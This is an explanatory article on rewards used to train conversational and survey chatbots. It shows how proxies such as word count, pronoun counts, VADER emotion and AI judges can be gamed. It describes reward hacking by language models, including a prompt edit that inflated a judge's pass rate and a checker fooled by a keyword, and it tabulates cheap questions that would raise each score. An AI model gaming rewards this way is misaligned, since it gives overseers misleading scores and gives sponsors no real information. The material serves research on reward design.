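# Reward signals for conversational quality: how replies are scored, and how the scores reward the wrong behaviour

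## What a conversational quality reward is, and why a stand-in measure can mislead

A conversational quality reward is a number that a program computes to rate a turn of conversation, so that a dialogue system can learn from it. The system learns through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Designers of chatbots and automated interviewers like this method because nobody can write out the right thing to say in every situation, while judging afterwards whether a conversation went well seems manageable, though it is hard to automate. Many conversational rewards count features of the text, such as its length or its emotional words, and a system can learn to bring out those features without the information that normally comes with them.

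### A survey chatbot as a learning problem

Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, built a chatbot at the University of Missouri that interviews students about life at their university. After each answer, the chatbot has to choose how to respond. It might ask for a concrete example, ask for more detail, change the topic, or just thank the student and wait.

Four terms describe this choice. The *state* is the information the system has when it chooses, such as the last two exchanges or a cruder summary like "short answer, no better than the one before". The *action* is the question it asks. The *reward* is the number it receives after the student replies. The *dialogue policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training changes that rule to increase the rewards.

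The benefit of a question can also come later. A change of topic may get a dull reply now and a revealing one two turns later, so most systems maximise a discounted sum of the rewards from each turn, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward that arrives three turns later counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

The learning algorithm receives a number and adjusts the model to raise it. Nothing in the algorithm refers to information or students, so the number has to reflect everything the designer cares about.

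### What a score can grade

In the survey case, the natural thing to score is the *elicited reply*, meaning what the student says in answer to the chatbot's question. *YIELD* (2026), a collection of 2,281 human dialogues that includes academic and journalistic interviews, court proceedings and oral histories, defines this reward as a function of the conversation so far, the question, and the respondent's next reply. This is a little odd, since the system's score depends on words that somebody else writes.

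A general-purpose assistant mostly answers questions, and a designer can score the user's reaction to those answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists reactions that carry a signal, including asking for the answer again, closing the tab, and writing an angry message. The angry message matters as evidence about the answer before it.

The remaining option is to score the *system's own answer* directly, and two kinds of grader are common. A reward model is trained on human preferences or reactions to predict how good a response is. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give each answer a score r such that the chance of people preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A in about 73% of comparisons. An AI judge is an existing language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the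 better of two, so it needs no such training. This is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

It helps to distinguish elicited replies, reactions and the system's own answers, because the same feature, such as length, means different things in each. A long elicited reply may come from a student with a lot to tell, a long reaction may be a complaint, and a long answer from the system may be padding.

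### Why designers use stand-ins

The survey's sponsor wants informative replies. A reply is informative to the extent that it tells its recipient something they did not already know, for a stated purpose. No program can measure this from the text alone, because the text doesn't contain the purpose or what the recipient already knows. Suppose a student writes, "My advisor cancelled three meetings in October, so I registered late." This is useful to an office reviewing its advising service, but it adds little if forty students have already reported the same advisor.

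People who know a conversation's purpose can judge its quality, but slowly. Tang and Shang note that survey researchers traditionally code open answers by hand after the interviews are over, which is too late for a chatbot that must choose its next question immediately. They also report that survey methodologists generally agree that no single indicator captures informativeness. Wang and colleagues write that, for language models in general, people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

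So designers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Word count is the obvious one, because details take words, and among ordinary survey answers the longer ones usually contain more detail. But a student could also write, "Honestly, I feel really strongly about advising, it matters so much to me and to all of us, and I just hope it gets better." That answer has twenty-five words, compared with eleven in the earlier student's comment about the advisor, and it expresses strong feeling but gives an advising office almost nothing to act on.

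### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general problem is older than chatbots. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

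In reinforcement learning, the corresponding failure is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a higher reward without getting better at what the designer wanted to measure, or while getting worse at it. Despite the name, this requires no intent, and a policy will do it by drifting towards whatever scores well.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The paper proves that if the system may adopt any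 policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the useless case where one of the two rewards is constant. This standard is very strict, because a single such pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how designers choose a proxy: they imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary policy did. This definition excludes the milder case where the score rises but quality stays the same, which also wastes people's time.

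*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. A system can produce three outputs, and the reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

| Output | Share before training | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

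Before training, the reward looks excellent. Its correlation with true quality, calculated from the table, is about 0.88, because A and B make up nearly all outputs and the reward ranks them correctly. However, a policy that maximises the reward always produces C, which raises average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40. The correlation was accurate when C was rare, but optimisation made C common. In the survey, A, B and C could be the replies that three different questions bring out, with C as the long, heartfelt, empty one.

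### Noise, and errors a policy can use

Some errors in a proxy don't reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks replies correctly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to argue that whether an error matters depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

Random noise is also fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy score equal to true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality. With equal variances, that is half a point, so true quality still rises with the score on average. This result depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's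 law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, so that enormous errors are rare but possible, optimizing hard for the measure can harm the goal.

Errors in a reward become a problem when they depend on something the policy controls. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly programs that mark answers in mathematics and coding. They distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to what the response looks like once its correctness is known, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic error that makes the reward too high is *exploitable* if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

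Random errors in the reward and errors a policy can exploit lead to very different outcomes. In one experiment they review, the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A different model, however, collapsed with 30% of rewards randomly flipped. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) held the overall error rate fixed and still found that errors tied to the policy's own behaviour did substantially more harm than independent ones, and that undeserved reward did more harm than undeserved penalty.

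Many features of a conversation can mislead a scorer, and length is the most obvious. Gao and colleagues describe the case where informativeness makes answers both longer and better. Length then correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. The survey chatbot can get longer replies by asking students to say more about how they feel, whether or not they have anything left to report. Wahi observes that retraining a model, picking the top-scoring of several drafts, and editing the system's instructions can all exploit a scorer that favours length. In a production system Wahi describes, one prompt edit raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at finding defects. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training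 on surface features made a legal model's answers wordier, heavier with jargon and more hedged, but no more correct.

The damage from optimising a stand-in measure often appears late. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The large model's score rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept rising, so somebody watching only the imitation's score would have missed the decline. When the system picked the best-scoring of n drafts, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far behaviour has moved from its starting point and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

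A few reward errors help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre outputs, and that a reward that scores those outputs unfairly low can speed up learning. Whether a reward is safe to train on therefore depends on which behaviour each error would encourage, as well as on the reward's accuracy.

### The first hand-built rewards for open conversation

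Reinforcement learning entered dialogue through systems with a definite task, such as making a reservation, where the designer can check whether the task got done. Open conversation has no such check. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote one by hand. Their starting point was a neural network trained on film subtitles, a type of model that tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. They let two copies talk to each other and scored each utterance on three terms:

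- **Ease of answering**, r₁. They listed eight dull replies and computed how probable each was after the utterance. The less probable, the higher the reward: r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a), where a is the utterance, s a dull reply and Nₛ its length.
- **Information flow**, r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are numerical representations of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Similar turns earn less.
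- **Coherence**, r₃, which is high when the utterance is probable given the preceding turns and the preceding turn is probable given the utterance.

The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Simulated conversations averaged 4.48 turns, up from 3.40 for the better of two comparison models. This increase is somewhat suspect because the count stopped at a dull phrase or at two nearly identical turns by one speaker, and r₁ and r₂ penalise much the same things. Human judgements are better evidence, although the judges were not asked how much they had learned from a reply. They preferred the new system's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the comparison model's 12%, but on single replies the split was 40% to 36%.

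The information term, r₂, also failed to prevent some repetitive conversations, in which the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age. Each turn differed from the same speaker's last one, so r₂ penalised it little, even though the speakers exchanged no information. Li and colleagues attributed these loops to the short conversation history the model could see, and conceded that a hand-written reward cannot cover what makes a conversation ideal.

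A year later Yu, Black and Rudnicky (2017), in *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content*, trained a chatbot that mixed promotion of a film with small talk. Their reward was a weighted sum of four terms: how appropriate each turn was, whether the conversation stayed on a topic for ten turns or more, "information gain", and conversation length. Automatic predictors, each about 73% accurate, supplied the first two. Information gain was the number of different words the system and the user had introduced between them. Length was the number of turns, on the assumption that people stay longer with a better system.

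In 50 human conversations per system, users rated the version with small talk 4.4 out of 5 for engagement, against 2.3 for a version that only delivered the pitch. This is decent evidence that small talk helps, but not that the reward does, since both versions trained on it. The results also show that two of the reward's terms move closely together. The pitch-only version averaged 39.3 different words over 5.3 turns, and the version with small talk averaged 67.2 over 15.8. Dividing these averages, new words per turn fell from about 7.4 to 4.3. Some drop is expected because words recur in any long conversation, but "information gain" still rises with every extra turn that contains an unused word, regardless of what the turn conveys. The system's own words count too, so a policy could raise the term without the user contributing anything.

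Designers have since used AI judges for much of the scoring, but they still build rewards from several parts. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines rewards for meaning, audio quality and consistent emotion in a voice system. Training on a single reward mainly improved the metric it targeted, while training on the rewards together improved both meaning and the naturalness of the audio.

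## Choosing the dimensions of a good reply and measuring each one

A designer who builds a reward from several parts has to choose those parts. Researchers studying survey chatbots have often taken theirs from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation generally cooperate by following four maxims. They give as much information as the conversation needs (quantity), say what they believe to be true (quality), keep to the point (relation) and express themselves clearly (manner). Grice wanted to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean, and he didn't offer a way to score replies.

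### Turning Grice's maxims into numbers

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, turned the maxims into four measures of a survey reply, and several later studies reuse them. A program calculates the first measure, informativeness. It looks up how common each word is in English and adds up the *surprisal* of the words, meaning how unexpected each one is:

I(reply) = Σ log₂(1/F(w))

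Here F(w) is a word's share of ordinary English text, averaged over four collections that include the British National Corpus and a set of online chats. The word "the" makes up roughly one word in sixteen, so it carries about 4 bits, while a word that appears once in a thousand words carries about 10.

People score the other three measures by hand, from 0 to 2:

| Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
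| Relevance | Has nothing to do with the question | Useful, but not a direct answer | Answers the question directly |
| Clarity | Illegible | Incomplete sentences, such as "very good" | Complete, readable sentences |
| Specificity | Generic, such as "I love it, it looks interesting" | Mentions something specific, such as the graphics | Specific, with detailed examples |

These measures leave out two parts of Grice's scheme, truthfulness and the upper limit on quantity. Xiao and colleagues considered truthfulness too difficult to assess, and suggested only that people who disclose more about themselves might be more authentic. Grice also asked speakers not to give more information than the exchange requires, but Xiao and colleagues defined informativeness as being "as informative as possible", so by their definition a reply can never be too long.

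For an overall score, they multiplied the three hand-coded scores for each reply and added up the products. They called the total the response quality index:

RQI = Σ relevance × clarity × specificity

A reply's three scores are multiplied, so it can earn at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points, and it earns nothing if any score is 0. "I love it, it looks interesting" is relevant and clear but generic, so it adds nothing to the total. The index does not include informativeness.

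### The field study

Xiao and colleagues tried out the measures with a market research firm that wanted gamers' opinions of two new game trailers. A panel company sent an ordinary online form to some gamers and a chatbot to others. The chatbot asked the same questions in the same order, but it could also acknowledge replies, ask for more and follow up. The study collected 282 completed surveys from the chatbot and 300 from the form. Two coders, who did not know which replies came from the chatbot, scored 5,238 replies to nine of the nineteen open questions. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement.

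The chatbot did better than the form on every measure. Its surveys averaged 283 bits, compared with 204 for the form, and its response quality index averaged 27.3 out of a possible 72, compared with 21.7.

Some of the gap in the index comes from people who never really took part. In 27 of the form surveys and 7 of the chatbot surveys, no reply was relevant, so the index is 0. Leaving these surveys out changes the averages to about 28.0 and 23.8 (calculated here from the group averages) and removes roughly a quarter of the gap. The same calculation for relevance alone removes about three-fifths of the gap, which suggests that the relevance score in this study largely detected junk replies.

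The comparison has other weaknesses. Among qualified people who opened the survey, 54% of those given the chatbot finished, compared with 24% of those given the form, so the people who finished may differ between the groups. The chatbot also prompted each participant for more information 2.9 times on average, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this prompting from that of the chatbot's other skills.

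### What the informativeness score measures

Across the 582 surveys, informativeness in bits correlates at 0.84 with word count, so the two measures share about 71% of their variance (0.84 squared). The chatbot's 39% lead in bits may therefore partly reflect a higher word count.

The group averages show more directly that answers to the chatbot contained more bits because they were longer. Dividing bits by words, which Xiao and colleagues did not do, gives 283.33/90.11 = 3.14 bits per word for the chatbot and 203.53/63.98 = 3.18 for the form. People wrote 41% more words to the chatbot, and on average the words were no rarer.

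Only the comparison between the groups is safe to use, because the absolute level is implausibly low. To carry 3.14 bits, a word would have to make up about 11% of English, and not even "the" is that common. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition, and one exchange it prints works out at about 12 bits per word. *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (Meng et al., 2024) reports an average informativeness score of 87.34 as indicating "a high level of richness". Because levels vary this much between studies, a score on its own is very weak evidence of richness.

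Informativeness does capture something beyond word count. It correlates with hand-coded specificity at 0.60, slightly higher than word count does, at 0.55. With word count held constant, the correlation is still about 0.30, calculated from the published correlations. So rarer words are modestly associated with more specific replies. But a system that learns to raise the sum can do so more easily by getting more words.

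The formula rewards repetition because it scores each word without considering the words before it. In information theory, the information in a message is the sum of log₂(1/P), where P is the probability of each word given all the words before it. If a student writes "registration was slow" twice, the second copy is easy to predict, so it carries almost no information, but the formula gives it as many bits as the first. Even the correct version would measure only how hard the words are to predict, so it would give a high score to a random string of words that conveys nothing to the reader.

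Words that appear in none of the four collections are another problem. For these words, F(w) is zero and log₂(1/F(w)) is infinite, so the program needs a special rule, which Xiao and colleagues do not describe. If the program skips unknown words, the title of a new game adds nothing to the score, although it may be the most useful word in the reply. If the program treats them as extremely rare, typing errors raise the score. At an assumed frequency of one in a hundred million, a string such as "asfasfas" would add about 27 bits, more than six times as much as "the". This was a practical concern in a survey of gamers, where the chatbot's separate gibberish detector was switched off for some questions because the general English text it was based on lacked many real game names.

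In the university survey, the formula would probably score the heartfelt but empty answer about advising higher than the shorter one about the cancelled meetings. The shorter answer would need more than twice as many bits per word to match its score.

### What follow-up questions improve

Newer experiments have used chatbots built on language models and measured more dimensions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran with 1,800 respondents in July 2024. One group answered without any follow-ups. In another, the chatbot could ask one follow-up per question, either to get more detail or to clarify an unclear answer. A third group only confirmed how the chatbot had classified their answers. Coders then checked the answers for six qualities without knowing which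 group each answer came from.

On two opinion questions, follow-up requests for detail raised the share of specific answers by about 50 percentage points and the share that gave reasons by about 35. Specificity rose by around 70 points on the question about the country's most important problem, but by about 30 on the one about the economy. The follow-ups did not improve relevance, completeness or comprehensibility, or make answers more repetitive.

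Relevance had little room to improve, since nearly all the answers were already on topic. If almost every reply gets full marks for relevance, a relevance reward can't help a policy choose between questions, though it may still be worth keeping as a guard against junk.

The chatbot also had drawbacks. It followed up on at least 96% of answers to each question, and interviews took about six minutes instead of three. Slightly more people dropped out after the first question, and those who stayed were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* (Barari, Slowinski and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier NORC experiment with 1,200 people, which also improved only specificity and detail. It found no improvement in quality among people who answered on mobile devices.

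Barari and colleagues also tried automatic measures, including entropy, which is higher when a reply spreads its words over a larger vocabulary. For a reply of n different words, entropy equals log₂ n, so eight different words give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. Entropy rose with the follow-ups, but it would have risen for almost any longer reply.

Another measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the words in one reply with the words that all respondents used. It did not rise, and sometimes it fell, which Barari and colleagues interpret as a sign that the extra words added nothing new to the sample. The measure is attractive because a sponsor learns most from a reply that differs from what other people have already said, but it also depends on length. Under the standard definition, a reply of n different words has a divergence equal to the average of log₂(1/q) minus log₂ n, where q is each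 word's share of everybody's words. The score therefore falls as replies get longer, even if their words are just as unusual. Long replies score higher on entropy and lower on divergence, so neither measure can show whether the answers told NORC anything new.

The kind of follow-up makes a difference too. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, had 64 people talk to a chatbot about stress caused by technology. For each person, the chatbot used one of four kinds of follow-up:

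- a request to describe what was happening
- a request for one particular occasion
- a request to clarify a phrase
- a question about why the person thought something was so

They applied Xiao and colleagues' measures to each of the 1,287 replies. Informativeness showed no overall difference between the four kinds of follow-up, but the hand-coded measures did. Asking for a particular occasion worked best overall, and the replies it produced were more relevant, more specific and clearer than the replies to "why" questions. Rewarding a policy only for informativeness would have done little overall to discourage "why" questions, although asking for a particular occasion did score higher on informativeness in two of the study's three parts.

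Participants decided when to end each conversation, and groups of equal size sent 404 replies to "why" questions and 228 to requests for a particular occasion. A score that adds up replies, as the response quality index does, could therefore favour a kind of question just because it keeps people typing. The study was small, and one researcher coded most of the replies. It also doesn't show that asking why is always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues got some of their best replies by asking people once to explain a rating they had just given.

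### Specific replies that leave out the person

A reply can be specific without including the information researchers wanted. Cuevas and colleagues had three chatbots interview 399 employees of a technology company about the values AI systems should follow. Two used the language model GPT-3.5 to write follow-up questions. The third always asked the participant to elaborate and then give an example.

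The researchers hand-coded 117 exchanges, each made up of a main question and two follow-ups. Besides the older measures, they used a "richness" scale from qualitative research. Two of its items concern the participant's replies. *Cognitive empathy* records whether a reply reveals why the person holds a belief, and *palpability* records whether it contains concrete personal evidence. About 87% of exchanges were relevant, 82% were clear and 52% got the top score for specificity. Only 32% revealed the person's reasons, and 22% contained personal evidence.

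In one exchange, a participant argued that AI must not cause emotional harm, and gave the example of a system that calls an overweight person fat. The exchange scored well on relevance, clarity and specificity, and contained 1,258 bits, compared with averages of 896 to 962 for the three chatbots. The coders gave no credit for reasons or personal evidence, because the participant never explained why emotional harm mattered and described no personal experience. But hypothetical examples count as evidence under the written coding guide, which suggests that even a yes-or-no scale for palpability is hard to apply consistently.

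The fixed follow-ups did about as well as the ones GPT-3.5 wrote, both on the older measures and on reasons and personal evidence. With only 39 coded exchanges per chatbot, the study could have missed a modest difference. But participants were less satisfied with the fixed questions, rating their satisfaction at 5.2 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.7 and 7.1 for the other two chatbots. A reward based only on the replies would have treated the three chatbots as nearly equal.

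A current model may well ask better questions than GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, but it would still need a reward that distinguishes personal evidence from specific detail. In 2023 that was hard to automate. Cuevas and colleagues asked GPT-4 to code the same exchanges and compared its codes with their own using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest kappa was 0.10 for reasons, 0.29 for personal evidence and 0.27 for specificity. When agreement is this low, it is very tempting to score whatever a program can count instead. Tang and Shang's AURA chatbot, for instance, scores length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity.

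### How a policy could raise each measure cheaply

A survey chatbot can raise its score most easily by asking questions that draw high-scoring answers, whether or not the sponsor learns anything from them. The table gives hypothetical examples for a university's survey about academic advising.

| Measure | What it captures | A cheap question that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness in bits | Mostly the number of words, and partly how rare they are | "Could you tell me the whole story again from the start?" |
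| Relevance | Whether the reply addresses the question | A question so broad that any reply answers it |
| Clarity | Whether a reader can follow the sentences | "Could you put that in a full sentence?" |
| Specificity | Named things and examples | "What was in the advisor's office?" |
| Reasons | Why the student holds a view | "Why?" after every reply, with credit for any "because" |
| Personal evidence | Concrete experience | A request for an anecdote the office has already heard forty times |
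| Self-disclosure | How many personal facts the student mentions | "Tell me about your family, your job and your pets." |
| Length | Effort, and willingness to keep writing | "Could you say a bit more?" |

Human coders can also give a high specificity score to a list that contains little information. Xiao and colleagues' example of top specificity praises a trailer for its "so many different scenes", characters, weapons and ways of fighting. That description would fit many action games, so the firm probably couldn't have done much with it.

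Self-disclosure is less relevant to the survey's purpose. Xiao and colleagues counted the kinds of personal information in each participant's self-introduction and found an average of 5.2 with the chatbot and 3.6 with the form. One participant mentioned being 44, being married and having a dog, none of which bears on a game trailer. The count correlated with specificity at only 0.25. A policy trained to raise the count may also collect unnecessary sensitive details, a privacy risk that Xiao and colleagues point out.

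None of the measures in the table checks whether a reply is true or whether the sponsor already knew it. An invented story about a cancelled meeting could get full marks for relevance, clarity, specificity and personal evidence.

### Length as a sign of effort

There is a reasonable case for counting words. Xiao and colleagues used length to measure engagement because participants received the same payment for finishing the survey however little they wrote, so extra words were a sign of effort. The replies were also very short. The averages of 64 and 90 words across all nineteen open questions come to between three and five words per question, and another ten words will often add something useful to a reply that short.

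The correlations partly support this. Word count correlated at 0.55 with specificity, 0.41 with clarity and 0.31 with relevance, while time spent on the survey barely correlated with any of the three. Word count was therefore a much better easily measured sign of effort than time. In the NORC experiment, too, length and specificity rose together when the chatbot asked for more.

Length is a good sign of effort when people decide for themselves how much to write. It is a weaker sign when a chatbot chooses questions to get longer replies, because length then partly reflects how persistently the chatbot asks for more. In Xiao and colleagues' study, participants gave more information in response to 71% of such requests.

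Two of the printed conversations show how mixed the results can be. In one, the chatbot asked about a favourite type of game, and the participant answered in four words. Asked for more, the participant added nineteen words about loving video games since childhood and following the latest trends. In the other, the participant was asked for a favourite type of game and an example, and gave three short replies without an example. After another nudge, the participant wrote, "mario kart is one of my favorites". That reply supplied the missing example, but scoring by word count would give it seven points and the reply about childhood nineteen.

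## Combining the dimensions into one score and training on it

A designer can offset some of the weaknesses of word count by adding other measures, but then has to decide how much weight to give each one. The AURA survey chatbot is a useful example because Tang and Shang publish the formulas, weights and starting values. Readers can work out which replies the score favours and compare that with the questions the chatbot learned to ask.

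### The four measures

Tang and Shang based the score on 467 replies that people at the University of Missouri gave to an earlier chatbot, TigerGPT, in 96 conversations. They call it LSDE, after its four parts, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- **Length** is the number of words divided by 29, with a maximum of 1. The median reply had 10 words, and about a quarter had 29 or more.
- **Self-disclosure** is the number of first-person pronouns, such as "I", "my" and "us", divided by 3, with a maximum of 1.
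- **Emotion** comes from VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). LSDE ignores the sign, so fury and delight earn the same.
- **Specificity** is the number of kinds of detail in the reply, divided by 3. The language model GPT-4o checks for a person or thing, a time, and a place.

Counting pronouns measures disclosure less precisely than counting kinds of personal information, as Xiao and colleagues do. For example, "I think the library opens at eight" contains one pronoun but reveals almost nothing about the speaker.

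The emotion measure tends to rise with length. According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, VADER adds up the ratings of the emotional words in a text and scales the total to fit its range. The version in NLTK, a Python language-processing library, turns a total of x into x/√(x² + 15), so a total of 2 gives 0.46, 4 gives 0.72 and 8 gives 0.90. Someone who writes "happy, grateful and delighted" therefore scores higher than someone who writes "happy". Adding the ratings also means that praise and complaint can cancel out, so a student with strong but mixed feelings may score close to 0.

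The correlations between the four measures show how much they overlap:

| | Length | Disclosure | Emotion | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Disclosure | 0.86 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Specificity | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |

Tang and Shang measured disclosure by the count of pronouns rather than their proportion, so that it would not depend mechanically on length. They attribute the 0.86 correlation between disclosure and length to the use of proportions, which fall as a text gets longer, but that would make the correlation negative. The count is a more likely explanation, because longer replies have more room for pronouns.

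Specificity is the measure closest to what a survey's sponsor wants, but it is usually zero. In the old data, 88.7% of replies had none of the three kinds of detail, 10.1% had one, 1.1% had two, and only one reply had all three.

### What the weights do

The composite score is a weighted sum:

Q = 0.20 × length + 0.20 × disclosure + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × specificity

Tang and Shang rejected equal weights of 0.25 because these would give too much influence to length, disclosure and emotion, which correlate with each other. But their own weights give those three measures the same total, 0.75, and only move 0.10 to emotion from the other two.

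Weights can also be a poor guide to how much each measure matters in practice. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, start from the standard formula for the variance of a weighted sum:

Var(Q) = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

A measure contributes more to the variance of the combined score if it varies more and if it correlates with the other measures. Specificity varies little and correlates only weakly with the others. The published percentages imply that its standard deviation is about 0.13, or 0.03 after multiplying by its weight, compared with 0.276 for the whole score. Specificity can therefore explain at most about 12% of the variance in the old scores, despite its weight of 25%, and about 5% if the other three measures vary about equally. It also supplies only about 0.011 of the average score of 0.328.

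Under the same assumption, length correlates with the combined score at about 0.9, although its weight is only 0.20. Specificity has a higher weight but correlates with it at only about 0.4.

Other composite scores have this problem. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found a large gap between a variable's stated importance and its real influence. They also found that, because the variables are correlated, often no set of non-negative weights can give them their stated importance.

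LSDE seems to be one of those cases. Beauducel and Kock offer a correction that makes each measure's correlation with the total proportional to its intended weight. Applied to the table above, with all four measures rescaled to equal variance, it gives weights of about −0.25 for length, 0.17 for disclosure, 0.38 for emotion and 0.18 for specificity. The negative weight means a shorter reply would score higher than a longer one with the same pronouns, emotion and detail, which few designers would want as a general rule.

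The correction also solves a slightly different problem from the one that matters in training. Variance describes the replies people have already given, while a policy changes which replies people give. For training, it is more useful to ask how much the score rises when a particular feature of a reply changes:

| Change to a reply | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| One more word, up to 29 | 0.007 |
| One more first-person pronoun, up to three | 0.067, plus 0.007 for the extra word |
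| One more kind of detail (who or what, when, where) | 0.083 |
| Wording that goes from neutral to 0.9 on VADER | 0.315 |

Getting a student to say when something happened adds about as much to the score as getting twelve more words of any kind. The score rises more if the student sounds very emotional than if they give all three kinds of detail.

### Two replies

Suppose the chatbot asks a student about campus facilities and gets one of these answers:

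**A.** "The lift in the library has been out since Monday."

**B.** "I really love it, and I honestly feel so happy and so grateful, because my experience has been amazing and wonderful and I just think that everything about it is great for me."

Reply A has ten words, no first-person pronouns and no emotional wording, but it names a thing, a place and a time. Reply B has 33 words, five first-person pronouns and no specifics, and 0.95 is a reasonable assumption for its emotion score.

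| | Length | Disclosure | Emotion | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 × 0.34 = 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33 | 0 | 0.73 |

Reply B scores more than twice as high as reply A, although a facilities office could use A to send somebody to fix the lift and could do nothing with B.

The problem extends beyond those two extreme examples. A reply with no specifics can score up to 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.75. A reply with every kind of detail but no pronouns or emotional wording can score at most 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, however long it is. AURA classes a reply as "high" from 0.6 upwards, so a factual, impersonal report can never qualify.

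The two answers about advising from the start of the subject have closer scores. Before emotion is added, the answer about the three cancelled meetings scores about 0.38, if GPT-4o counts the advisor as a person and October as a time. The heartfelt answer with no details scores about 0.37. Emotion can add up to 0.35, so it decides which answer scores higher.

Tang and Shang describe LSDE as a measure of both engagement and quality. The ranking is easier to defend as a measure of engagement, since the student who wrote B does sound involved. But Tang and Shang also want the chatbot to collect "richer, more detailed feedback", and their checks don't show that higher-scoring replies provide more of it. They inspected GPT-4o's specificity labels on 50 replies and point out that the scores of the 467 replies cover the whole range from 0 to 1. That spread shows that the score distinguishes between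 replies, but random scores would too. Nobody compared the scores with human judgements of how much information each reply contained.

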